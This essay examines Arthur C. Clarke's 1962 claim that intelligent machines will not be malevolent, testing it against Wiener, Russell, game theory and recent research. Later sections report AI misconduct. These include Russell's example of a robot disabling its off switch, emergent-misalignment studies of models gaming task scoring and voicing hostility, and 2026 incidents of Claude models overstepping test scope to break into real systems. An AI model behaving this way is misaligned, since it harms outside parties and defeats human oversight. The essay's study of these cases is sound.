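# Arthur C. Clarke's 1962 dismissal of malevolent machines

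## What Clarke wrote, and the chapter it comes from

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was an English writer of science fiction and popular science. In one chapter of *Profiles of the Future*, his 1962 book of essays on the limits of technology, he predicted that intelligent machines would take over from human beings and dismissed as absurd the idea that they must be hostile. The dismissal has since come up in debates about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

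Malevolence here means wishing harm to someone for its own sake, so a machine that hurts people as a side effect of its work, or as a means to something else, is not malevolent. Replacement means machines taking over humanity's place as the leading intelligence on Earth, whether or not they are hostile and whether or not humans die out. Clarke predicted replacement and ridiculed the fear of malevolence. Since humans could go extinct or lose control of machines without any ill will on the machines' part, his ridicule is not by itself a reason to think AI risk is smaller.

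By 1962 Clarke was well known as a forecaster and novelist. According to the Clarke Foundation's *Biography*, he served in the Royal Air Force as a radar instructor and technician. In 1945 he published a paper on satellites that match the Earth's rotation, so that they stay above one spot and can relay radio around the world. He took a degree in physics and mathematics in 1948, twice headed the British Interplanetary Society, and moved to Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) in 1956. The future novelist Michael Crichton, then a Harvard student, reviewed *Profiles of the Future* for the university newspaper in 1963. In the review, *The Shape of the Future*, Crichton credited Clarke with seventeen volumes of science fiction and great skill as a popularizer, and warned that he was "not always serious about his predictions". Crichton did not mention the remarks on hostile machines.

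### The text and its editions

The chapter, "The Obsolescence of Man", began as a magazine article. In the bibliography to *Arthur C. Clarke* (2018), Westfahl traces it to the July 1961 issue of *Playboy*, under the title "Machina ex Deus". A description of the issue by the second-hand dealer Elizabeth's Bookshop gives the title as "Machina Ex Deux", as does a reader's page of extracts, Scrapbox's *Profiles Of The Future / Arthur C. Clarke*. Both versions reverse *deus ex machina*, the god lowered by stage machinery to end a play. Neither is good Latin, though "Deus" makes more sense. Westfahl admits that the bibliography may contain errors, and the dealer may well have copied the title from the magazine itself, so only the printed 1961 issue would settle the spelling.

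Victor Gollancz in London and Harper & Row in New York published the book in 1962, with "The Obsolescence of Man" as the eighteenth of nineteen chapters. Revised editions followed in 1973, 1982 and 1999, and Clarke's collected essays, also published in 1999, include the chapter. Clarke recalled in the last edition that the book began as a *Playboy* series in 1961. That is slightly off, since Westfahl lists one of the *Playboy* pieces under July 1960 and another chapter in *Holiday* magazine under May 1960.

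The fullest text freely available online comes from the 1999 edition. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, posted long extracts from it and noted where they differ from the 1962 book. Most of the changes are updates. In the 1962 book, the space probes are "Prospectors and Rangers" rather than Voyagers and Pathfinders, a submarine carries sixteen megatons of explosive power rather than a hundred, and a computer as complex as a brain takes up one floor of the Empire State Building.

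Arsov notes no change in the paragraph on malevolent machines, which is fair evidence, though not proof, that Clarke wrote it in the same words in 1962. Arsov's notes are incomplete. They omit the 1999 chapter's mention of the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by IBM's computer Deep Blue, which happened in the 1990s. They also don't record that the Scrapbox extracts, from an unnamed edition, have "less intelligent than men" where the 1999 text has "less intelligent than us". Those extracts contain, in nearly the same words, the sentences on tools, on machines escaping control and on the union of human and machine, but not the dismissal. The dismissal's exact wording is therefore established for 1999 and very probable for 1962. Whether *Playboy* printed the same sentences in July 1961 is unconfirmed.

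### The passage

In the first of the paragraph's five sentences, Clarke dismisses a "popular idea" that he blames on comics and cheap science fiction: that intelligent machines "must be malevolent entities", enemies of the human race. He calls it "so absurd that it is hardly worth wasting energy to refute it". The word "must" means he is rejecting only the claim that intelligent machines necessarily hate people, which a single friendly machine would refute. The sentence doesn't address the view that machines might turn hostile, or might do great damage without any hostility.

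Clarke then jokes that he is "almost tempted to argue" that only unintelligent machines can be malevolent, and he expects agreement from anyone who has tried to start a "baulky outboard motor". Taken literally, this would be a much stronger claim than his first, since it would mean that intelligence rules out malevolence. But the joke depends on readers knowing that the motor has no motives. Clarke does not pursue the possibility it illustrates, that a machine can make trouble for its owner without any motive.

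In the third sentence, Clarke writes that those who picture machines as active enemies are "merely projecting their own aggressive instincts ...", into a world that has no such instincts. This projection argument is mostly a diagnosis of the people who fear machines, but it also assumes that machines have no aggression because they inherited nothing from the jungle.

Next Clarke states a rule: "The higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness." He gives no example and no qualification. The claim is important to his argument because it is the only one of the five sentences that offers a positive reason to expect good behaviour from machines. Lack of aggression would not be such a reason, since a machine with no aggressive instincts could still be indifferent to people.

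Last, Clarke imagines a war between men and machines and remarks that "it is easy to guess who will start it", meaning that humans will. Even if he is right about who would be to blame, humans would not necessarily be safe, because they could lose a war they started against more capable machines.

### The argument of the chapter

In the book's introduction, Clarke explains how to read the chapters. He is writing about technology and mostly leaves society aside. He considers what is possible, without trying to say when it will happen, and where two possibilities conflict he describes each "as if the other did not exist". In the final chapter he adds that he has tried in each case to go "to the end of the line". A reader may therefore take the machine takeover as one possible future among several. These caveats apply less to his dismissal of malevolent machines, because it is a claim about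 what intelligent machines would be like in any future.

Clarke's argument starts about a million years ago, with a primate that picked up sticks and stones. Tool use favoured creatures that walked upright, had deft hands and could do without large canine teeth, and so gradually produced a new kind of animal. Clarke quotes the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn in support and sums up by saying that tools invented man. Tools also led to the extinction of the ape-men who had first used them. Clarke thinks the cycle is now about to begin again, and that "the machine is going to take over". The difference is that the ape-men's tools caused them to evolve into their successors, whereas "The tool we have invented is our successor."

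Clarke knows the idea is old. He traces it back through Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.*, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, *Frankenstein* and the Faust legend to Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, and he grants that three thousand years of doubts about technology are justified "from the self-centred, human point of view". He answers that this point of view will not be the most important one for much longer. On Clarke's own account, then, anyone who cares what happens to human beings has good reason to worry about where technology leads. His later charge of absurdity applies only to the belief that the machines must hate us.

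Clarke writes that machines can think and may one day think humankind "off the face of the Earth". He rejects the belief, comforting to many people, that a computer can never outdo its programmers. He adds, borrowing from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, that even machines less intelligent than people might "escape from our control by sheer speed of operation". He then says there is every reason to expect machines much more intelligent than their builders.

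Clarke first supports that expectation with arguments about size and speed. He puts the number of neurons in a human brain at about ten billion. In the 1950s a neurophysiologist had said that an electronic model of the brain would be as large as the Empire State Building and would need Niagara Falls to cool it. Clarke responds by citing the progress of electronics. According to the 1999 text, engineers learned to pack up to 100,000 components into a cubic foot in the 1950s, a million in the 1960s, and hundreds of millions in the 1970s. The brain, which fits its neurons into a tenth of a cubic foot, was still about a thousand times denser, but electronic parts already ran a million times faster than neurons. The mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones. Clarke concludes that a computer equal to a human brain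 need be no bigger than a matchbox. His calculation addresses how much space the hardware would need, but not how to make it think.

Clarke's second argument concerns materials. He points out that the eye is a camera made of water and jelly, and a poor one, since a reader who stares at the middle letter of "photography" cannot see the whole word clearly. No known creature on Earth has an organ for detecting radio waves or radioactivity. A body also has to grow several billionfold and then rebuild itself continuously, and Clarke is astonished that any energy is left for thinking. He admits that these defects are partly unavoidable in anything able to evolve, and that there may be no other route to intelligence, since a lifeless planet could hardly go straight from metal ores to computers. But he considers life's advantage temporary, writing that "though intelligence can arise only from life,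 it may then discard it."

Clarke argues that space favours machines over people. If the known universe were the size of the Earth, he reckons, the part where people can live without protective equipment would be about the size of an atom. Machines can stand the heat, cold and pressure of other worlds, and can wait out journeys of centuries. He thinks space will also make them more intelligent, because intelligence is "developed by struggle and conflict". As a contrast, he offers whales and porpoises, which left a hard life on land for an easy one in the sea and, as far as anyone knows, make little use of their large brains. His view of conflict fits poorly with his claim about cooperation a few pages later. If conflict produces high intelligence, a reader might well expect that intelligence to show some trace of it, and Clarke does not explain why it wouldn't.

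Clarke suspects that the question of where this leaves Man has no great importance, "except, of course, to Man". He compares human anxieties to those of the Neanderthals when *Homo sapiens* appeared, which is not reassuring, since the Neanderthals died out.

Clarke is more cheerful about the short term. He thinks there may be a brief golden age in which people glory in the power of their new partners, followed by a union of people and machines. He credits the idea of union to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their bodies part by part until only the brain remained. Two American researchers, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, later coined the word "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism, for a body with machines attached to it or built into it. Clarke looks forward to people joining themselves to machines and temporarily becoming a spaceship, a submarine or a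 television network.

Clarke doubts that the partnership can last. The organic part may become "such a hindrance that it has to be discarded", and he believes he has shown why this must happen. He does not specify who would discard it. In the preceding chapter, "Brain and Body", he pictures people who have left the flesh behind and pity those still living in it, which suggests a choice that individuals make. If machines instead dropped their human partners for slowing them down, people would lose their place without any say, even if no machine wished them harm. The danger to people differs greatly between these cases, but Clarke does not distinguish them when he concludes that "we have nothing to regret, and certainly nothing to fear".

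Clarke supports that verdict in the next paragraph, on malevolent machines. There he addresses only one reason for fear, that the machines would be our enemies. He has already given two others, machines too fast for people to control and an organic partner that has become a hindrance, and his only answer to those is the claim about cooperation.

Clarke concedes that "however friendly and helpful" the machines are, most people will find it bleak for humanity to end up as a "pampered specimen in some biological museum", even one as large as the Earth. He finds this attitude hard to share, arguing that no individual lives for ever, so the species has no reason to expect to. He closes with Friedrich Nietzsche's image of man as "a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman", and calls that "a noble purpose to have served". The comparison with individual death is weaker than it sounds,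 because people who accept that they will die still care a great deal about when it happens and who causes it, and they can care about the same things on behalf of their species.

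## Is fear of hostile machines only projection?

Clarke's paragraph on malevolent machines conflates three claims that need separate support: that intelligent machines need not be malevolent, that they will not be, and that they are not dangerous. His "must be" commits him only to the first and weakest claim, which few people who have thought about the subject would dispute. His remark about projection addresses the second, which is more controversial. But his verdict that we have "certainly nothing to fear" requires the third, and a machine could be dangerous without malice, just as an avalanche is.

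### The projection argument

Clarke's projection argument, which he makes in one sentence, has three steps. Humans are aggressive because aggression helped their ancestors survive and breed. Machines have no such ancestors, so they have no aggressive instincts. People who expect aggression from machines must therefore be projecting their own.

The premise about humans is reasonable, and the premise about machines was true of every computer in 1962. But to conclude that machines would be peaceable, Clarke also has to assume that natural selection is the only possible source of hostility, and he doesn't argue for this. Engineers could build hostility in deliberately, as they might for a weapon, and a machine that learns by imitating people could pick it up from them. The diagnosis at the end is weak for a different reason, since the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is correct. Someone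 who fears dogs because of a childhood bite may still be facing a dangerous dog.

Two scientists gave better versions of the argument in 2015, when the website Edge asked its contributors about machines that think. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said the goal comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate, and argued that an artificial mind could just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

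This argument is stronger than Clarke's because it explains why intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine hostile. But if goals are separate from intelligence, as Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also holds, a clever machine has no built-in tendency to be kind either.

Mark Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, argued from evolutionary biology that self-interest belongs to things that reproduce, and that computers "don't mind, much less worry" if someone turns them off. Because machines are selfless by nature, Pagel expected people to find it easy to teach them to cooperate, as with driverless cars travelling nose to tail at high speed. But Pagel conceded that machines that had to compete for electricity or fuel, and could change their own behaviour, might become self-interested and eventually capable of "unspeakable" acts. People would have to set that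 process going, and Pagel thought it would have nothing to do with intelligence, since some viruses do unspeakable things to humans. The virus example offers little reassurance, because viruses kill people without malice.

Law & Liberty's *Should We Fear Our Machine Overlords?*, an essay responding to warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, makes a similar argument with similar exceptions. Developers might produce AI through "a kind of tournament of creation" that resembles evolution, and cyborgs might be malevolent because they would retain a human will to power. The point about cyborgs applies directly to Clarke, who predicted a union of people and machines, because during that stage, at least, the human brain would bring the instincts of the jungle with it.

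Even with these exceptions, the projection argument still refutes the idea that any sufficiently clever machine will want to rule. But it no longer supports a general forecast that machines won't be hostile, because that depends on how people make them.

### Harm without malice

Clarke knew of an argument that machines could be dangerous without malice. His chapter quotes Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which appeared in *Science* fourteen months before the *Playboy* version of the chapter. Wiener wanted to correct the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

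Wiener's evidence was a checkers program at IBM. It reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to such things as the number and mobility of the pieces. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines already escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. He thought people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps only after it had finished its task, in which case their criticism would be useless until "long after it is relevant".

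Wiener added that being able to stop a machine is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to stop it. He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because the body sends no information about where the limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In a graver example, a learning machine trained on war games might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. Wiener warned that people using a machine too fast to interrupt must be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

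None of these machines hates anyone. Wiener comes closest to describing a conflict of wills in an analogy with slavery, where he observes that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Even there, the clever Greek slave manages his Roman master without needing to hate him.

Clarke quotes Wiener's claim in the article that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", followed by an ellipsis in the text that Arsov reproduces. In *Science*, Wiener continues the sentence by saying that in doing so they "may be both effective and dangerous". Arsov marks cuts to the chapter with square brackets, so the omission is probably Clarke's own. Clarke also keeps Wiener's point about speed but stops quoting just before Wiener asks that human understanding keep pace with machine performance, in order to ward off "disastrous consequences".

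Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. In the extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insists that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has been put in comes out. He says that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down.

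This answers the fear of malevolence fairly well, but it doesn't answer Wiener, because the bottle factory has no will of its own and does exactly what its owner told it to do. Clarke agreed with Samuel only that there was nothing to fear. He couldn't use Samuel's reassurance, because he agreed with Wiener about what machines could do.

The press didn't help keep the issues apart. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about Wiener headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil", and another from 1960 in which IBM experts promise that electronic brains will not take over. Readers of the first could easily have come away with the idea Clarke ridiculed, that machines would be malevolent, although Wiener's article doesn't make that claim.

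Samuel never changed his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears "largely unjustified". Two decades without a disaster are some evidence for that view, but mostly about machines that people could still outthink and unplug. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener in 1952 had badly underestimated how far computers would develop, but that is little reason to worry less about more capable ones.

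### The coffee robot

Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" deserve more attention than he gave them. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying in operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a simple example in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016. A robot whose sole purpose is to fetch coffee will fail if someone turns it off on the way. If it can work this out, it has a reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone likely to interfere. The same reasoning applies if the robot's purpose is laundry or cancer research.

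The robot in this example has no survival instinct and no grudge. Pagel is right that computers don't mind being turned off, but a machine can have a reason to prevent it without minding. Like Clarke, Russell dismisses the film version of the danger, calling the theory that "spontaneously evil machine consciousness" will lead armies of killer robots "just silly". His concern, which he takes from Wiener, is a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. So a person can accept everything Clarke wrote about malevolence and still be alarmed by the prospect of such a machine.

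Pinker had anticipated part of this. He considered an AI so good at one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it sacrifices another, such as human safety. He answered that engineers will install safeguards, as they do for table saws and cars, and that progress is slow enough for people to correct each version before building the next. When he considers whether a machine would disable the safeguards, Pinker asks, "Why would it want to?" Russell's robot would have a reason to, because the safeguard would stop it from fetching the coffee. The comparison with table saws is weak because a table saw can't plan a way around its guard.

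Pinker's better point is that mistakes can be corrected gradually, though this depends on progress being slow and on people noticing the mistakes in time. In 2015 he put human-level AI at "the standard 15-to-25 years away" and called progress "hype-defyingly slow", but progress has since been faster than he described.

The coffee robot would resist being switched off only if it understood what an off switch does, planned far enough ahead to act on that, and pursued its one goal without regard to anything else, so the example does not prove that every advanced machine will resist its owners. Russell thinks designers can avoid the third condition. He proposes machines whose purpose is to serve human values but which remain uncertain what those values are. Such a machine could take a person reaching for the switch as a sign that it was about to do something wrong, and would then have a reason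 not to interfere. Russell considers the problem "feasible but not easy", a view far from both Clarke's confidence and the fear of killer robots.

### Machines trained on human writing

Clarke could assume that machines would inherit no aggression because they did not evolve. Today's language models have no genes either, but developers train them on enormous quantities of text, much of it written by people, including a great deal about conquest, revenge and cruelty. The models could therefore learn aggression from human writing.

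Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training on a narrow task can be enough to bring out hostile behaviour in language models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their experiment, they fine-tuned (further trained) models on answers containing code with security holes. The models went on to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, so the apparent purpose of the insecure code evidently mattered as well as its flaws.

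Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four smaller open models. They trained some models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and others on good answers from the same field, using 5,400 examples in each case. They then asked every model eight open-ended questions, thirty times each, and had another language model grade the answers. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent for those trained on good answers.

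To find the source of the behaviour, the same researchers identified features (patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a theme or style) that had grown stronger in the misaligned models. Boosting one such feature in a well-behaved model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent. Another feature made a model output "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found stories about villains, domination and coercion, including fan-site descriptions of fictional characters. Clarke blamed comics and low-quality science fiction for giving people the wrong idea about machines. Similar material may now be contributing to misaligned answers from the machines themselves.

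The source of the feature is uncertain because the companies behind the four models have not published their training data, and a document that activates a feature did not necessarily create it. Further training on the human-written documents also failed to reproduce the effect cleanly. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, from a model that was incoherent in about a third of its answers. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material worked better, producing about 10 percent misaligned answers with far less incoherence. Exposure to villains is therefore not sufficient, and the form of the training examples also matters.

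Researchers also disagree about whether a model acquires an evil character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, test questions that were closer to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representations tended to get more evil answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the effect by about half. Models that were merely following an instruction to act evil showed no such pattern. These results count against a wholesale switch of personality and fit better with Vetter and colleagues' finding that several features can each produce their own kind of misaligned answer.

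Both studies counted hostile sentences, which doesn't show that a model wishes anyone harm. A model that writes about enslaving humanity may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Clarke's prediction that machines won't be malevolent could therefore still be true, but his reason for it has failed, because machines without our ancestry can reproduce our aggression in words. A machine with access to other computers can also take actions as well as write.

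There is some evidence that the problem extends to models' actions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to game the scoring of their tasks under realistic training conditions. After standard safety training, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as agents. The misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the association between gaming the score and bad conduct. As with the educational code, the meaning people attach to an act seems to affect what else a model learns from it.

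Cleaning up the text that models first learn from may not be enough to keep them from becoming misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that early training shapes a model's ordinary behaviour, but that all four models in the study became misaligned after narrow harmful training, including those that had behaved best beforehand.

### Recklessness in the 2026 incidents

Real incidents have since caused harm without any sign of malice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and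 had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In an earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had blamed its own operational security along with "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

Pagel could fairly object that people made the configuration error and gave the models false information. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. But a separate case is harder to explain that way. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

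Anthropic has an interest in how the public understands these events, and recklessness is less alarming than hostility. The company has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate with access to transcripts and staff. Even if Anthropic's account is right, it is evidence only that harm doesn't require malice, since four break-ins are very far from human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

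The four incidents show that human criticism can come late. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and discovered it only in August, while gathering material for METR.

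## Does greater intelligence bring greater cooperation?

Since machines could do harm without malice, Clarke's verdict that people have nothing to fear depends on his claim about cooperation: "The higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness." This is not true of all intelligent beings, because some swindlers are very clever. It may be true as a rule with exceptions, but such a rule is less comforting, since one uncooperative machine could do a great deal of damage if it were powerful enough. Clarke also doesn't say whom the intelligent cooperate with. The members of a cartel cooperate closely at everyone else's expense, and machines could likewise cooperate with one another in ways that harm people.

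### Would immoral intelligence destroy itself?

Clarke gave no example in the chapter, but he later offered a reason when talking about aliens. *The Panic Broadcast* (Koch, 1970) includes an interview with him from 19 October 1969. Howard Koch, who wrote the radio version of *The War of the Worlds* that frightened American listeners in 1938, asked him whether real visitors from space would be monsters or civilized beings. Clarke thought "unmotivated malevolence" unlikely. He said that higher moral values would accompany very high intelligence, because without them "intelligence is self-destructive".

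Clarke told Koch that he had suggested this in quite a few essays. One of them, *When Earthman and Alien Meet* (Clarke, 1968), called insanely malevolent invaders the least plausible kind of visitor, because they would have destroyed themselves long before reaching Earth. Clarke argued that any race able to cross interstellar space must already have "conquered its own inner demons".

The argument is that intelligence gives a species the means to wipe itself out, so only species with some restraint last long enough to build starships. That is plausible for old civilizations, although Clarke had no example of one, and he conceded in the same essay that too much brain might prove a fatal evolutionary accident. The argument doesn't carry over to machines, because people would meet a new machine before any self-destructive tendency had had time to destroy it. If the machine did destroy itself,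 it might well kill them too.

A species can also avoid destroying itself by keeping the peace among its own members while treating outsiders badly. Clarke complained, for example, that humans were exterminating the blue whale, which has a larger brain than theirs, and that hardly anyone felt guilty about it.

Clarke allowed for exceptions. He told Koch that even a benevolent race that lost its home planet might see no alternative to conquering another solar system, which he considered "unlikely but certainly not impossible". In the essay he had argued that such refugees would do better to cooperate. The Moon and the asteroids would supply all the raw materials they needed, and the Sun all the energy, since the Earth intercepts only one part in two billion of its radiation. He added that even a supercivilization "might think twice about tangling with us" because humans had 100-megaton bombs.

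These are sensible reasons to expect peace, but they depend on the aliens' circumstances and would apply equally to stupid aliens who somehow reached Earth. Machines built here, by contrast, would start out using the same land and electricity as people, and they might have little to fear from people's weapons.

### When cooperation pays

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, can show how much cooperation depends on intelligence and how much on circumstances. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 points against 3, or 1 against 0), even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Is intelligence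 at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes the usual conclusion that perfectly rational but selfish people should defect in a single anonymous game.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. It will be low if the player is impatient or if the game is likely to end soon. Cooperating throughout is worth

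3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*),

while defecting from the start brings 5 points once and 1 point in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when *w* is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. When *w* is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. When *w* is 0.3, defection is worth more, at about 5.4 points to cooperation's 4.3.

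This is the case that most favors Clarke. A stupid player may take the 5 points without foreseeing the punishment, while an intelligent one looks ahead and cooperates, even if neither player is kind. But intelligence doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each player expects the other always to defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

The calculation also assumes that the partner can punish defection. Suppose the partner is too weak to do much, so a defector gets 5 points in the first round and 4 in every later round. Cooperation would then require a weight of at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 4), or 2, which is impossible because the weight must be below 1 for these sums to be finite. Defecting is better in every round, since even 4 points is more than the 3 from cooperating. The required weight rises as the punishment gets weaker. It is two thirds if a defector gets 2 points in each later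 round, and once a defector gets 3, no amount of patience is enough. A more intelligent player with such a weak partner will only notice sooner that defecting earns more points.

If machines became much more capable than people, people might be in the weak partner's position. Clarke himself raised this possibility in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), writing that when ultraintelligent machines arrive, "we may be the 'other animals'".

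A strong player might still cooperate with a helpless one out of concern for it. If a player values each of its partner's points at two thirds of one of its own, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 2 = 5 to it, as much as the 5 points from exploiting the partner in the first round and more than the 4 points in later rounds. Intelligence can show a player that cooperation serves its goals, but it does not make the player want its partner to do well, and a partner who cannot punish has to rely on that concern.

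### Experiments with people

The economist Garett Jones published the best-known comparison of intelligence and cooperation in 2008. According to *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017), a post on an economics blog, Jones collated 36 studies of the repeated prisoners' dilemma among American college students from between 1959 and 2003. He measured intelligence by each school's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. According to the abstract that Collins reproduces, students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points on their school's average. According to a summary on Econlib, students at the best schools cooperated about 15 percent more than typical college students.

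A comparison between schools can't establish that intelligence was the cause. Commenters in a forum discussion, *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, suggested that a cooperative learning atmosphere might raise both test scores and cooperation. Jones had excluded private schools to check for this, but the commenters thought that was a poor test. The original poster also warned against drawing any conclusion about AI or intelligent aliens, "which don't have our motivations".

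Later experimenters tested the players themselves with Raven's matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel found that a pair's average score helped predict whether both would cooperate, and that high scorers were more likely to reciprocate cooperation in the second round.

*Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2015) compared two groups that played separately and were similar except that one had higher scores. Both began with about the same rate of cooperation. The rate then rose to almost 100 percent in the high-scoring group and declined in the other, as small differences in how players responded to their partners' earlier moves added up. The blog post *cooperative smarts* (2015) quotes the researchers' estimates of the strategies players used. Low scorers defected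 in every round more than half the time, while high scorers practically never did. About 67 percent of high scorers' play and 45 percent of low scorers' play followed one of two cooperative strategies: the unforgiving one in the calculation above, or tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move.

This is good evidence that intelligence can help people cooperate. But the difference between the groups disappeared when Proto and colleagues lowered the chance that the game would continue. According to *cooperative smarts*, the low scorers were then, if anything, slightly more cooperative. A lower chance of another round means a lower *w*, so the brighter players' behavior roughly matched the calculation, since they cooperated when the future mattered enough to them. Jones offers a similar explanation, that people with higher IQs are more perceptive about the game's rules and more patient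 about its rewards.

In a single game, with no future rounds to consider, intelligence may even reduce cooperation. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* predicted that brighter players would be quicker to understand that defecting was the better choice, and found that they did defect more. The evidence on single games is mixed, however. The forum discussion mentions an experiment, cited in a footnote by Jones, in which more intelligent people cooperated more.

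In most of this work, players didn't know how intelligent their partners were. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told them, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the brighter players put less trust in partners they knew to be less able. The researchers also used a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. When the gap between the two payoffs was small, disclosure made coordination harder because the brighter players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

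A bright student may have withheld cooperation only because a less able partner seemed unlikely to return it, which would be distrust rather than exploitation. Still, Clarke was predicting how very intelligent beings would treat much less intelligent ones, and this is the only one of these experiments in which players were told of a gap in intelligence. The result counts against his prediction, even though the gap between two students is tiny compared with the one he had in mind.

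### Experiments with language models

Researchers have run similar games with language models, because they can directly vary how much the models reason. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game, which poses the same dilemma to several players. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pool, which the experimenters double and share out equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping the points and taking a share of what the others put in.

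OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed 96 percent of the time, while the company's o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 20 percent. Because the models also differ in other ways, the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason in steps, and five or six steps cut its cooperation nearly in half. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less overall.

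In a single game, o1 only did what game theorists expect of a selfish player. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with Clarke's claim, because the models played many rounds and could pay to reward contributors or punish free riders. The ability to punish should make cooperation worthwhile for a player who looks ahead. Some ordinary models built up and kept high levels of cooperation, but the o1 series struggled to. Other models wavered, cooperated less over time or stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened.

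*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports results more favourable to reasoning. The researchers ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance that the game would end after each round. OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, even when this was disastrous for them. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving after a defection. The models' written explanations covered how long the game might last and what the opponent would probably do, and the researchers concluded that this reasoning influenced their moves. All three companies' models could reason about the game, so the differences between them probably come more from training than from intelligence.

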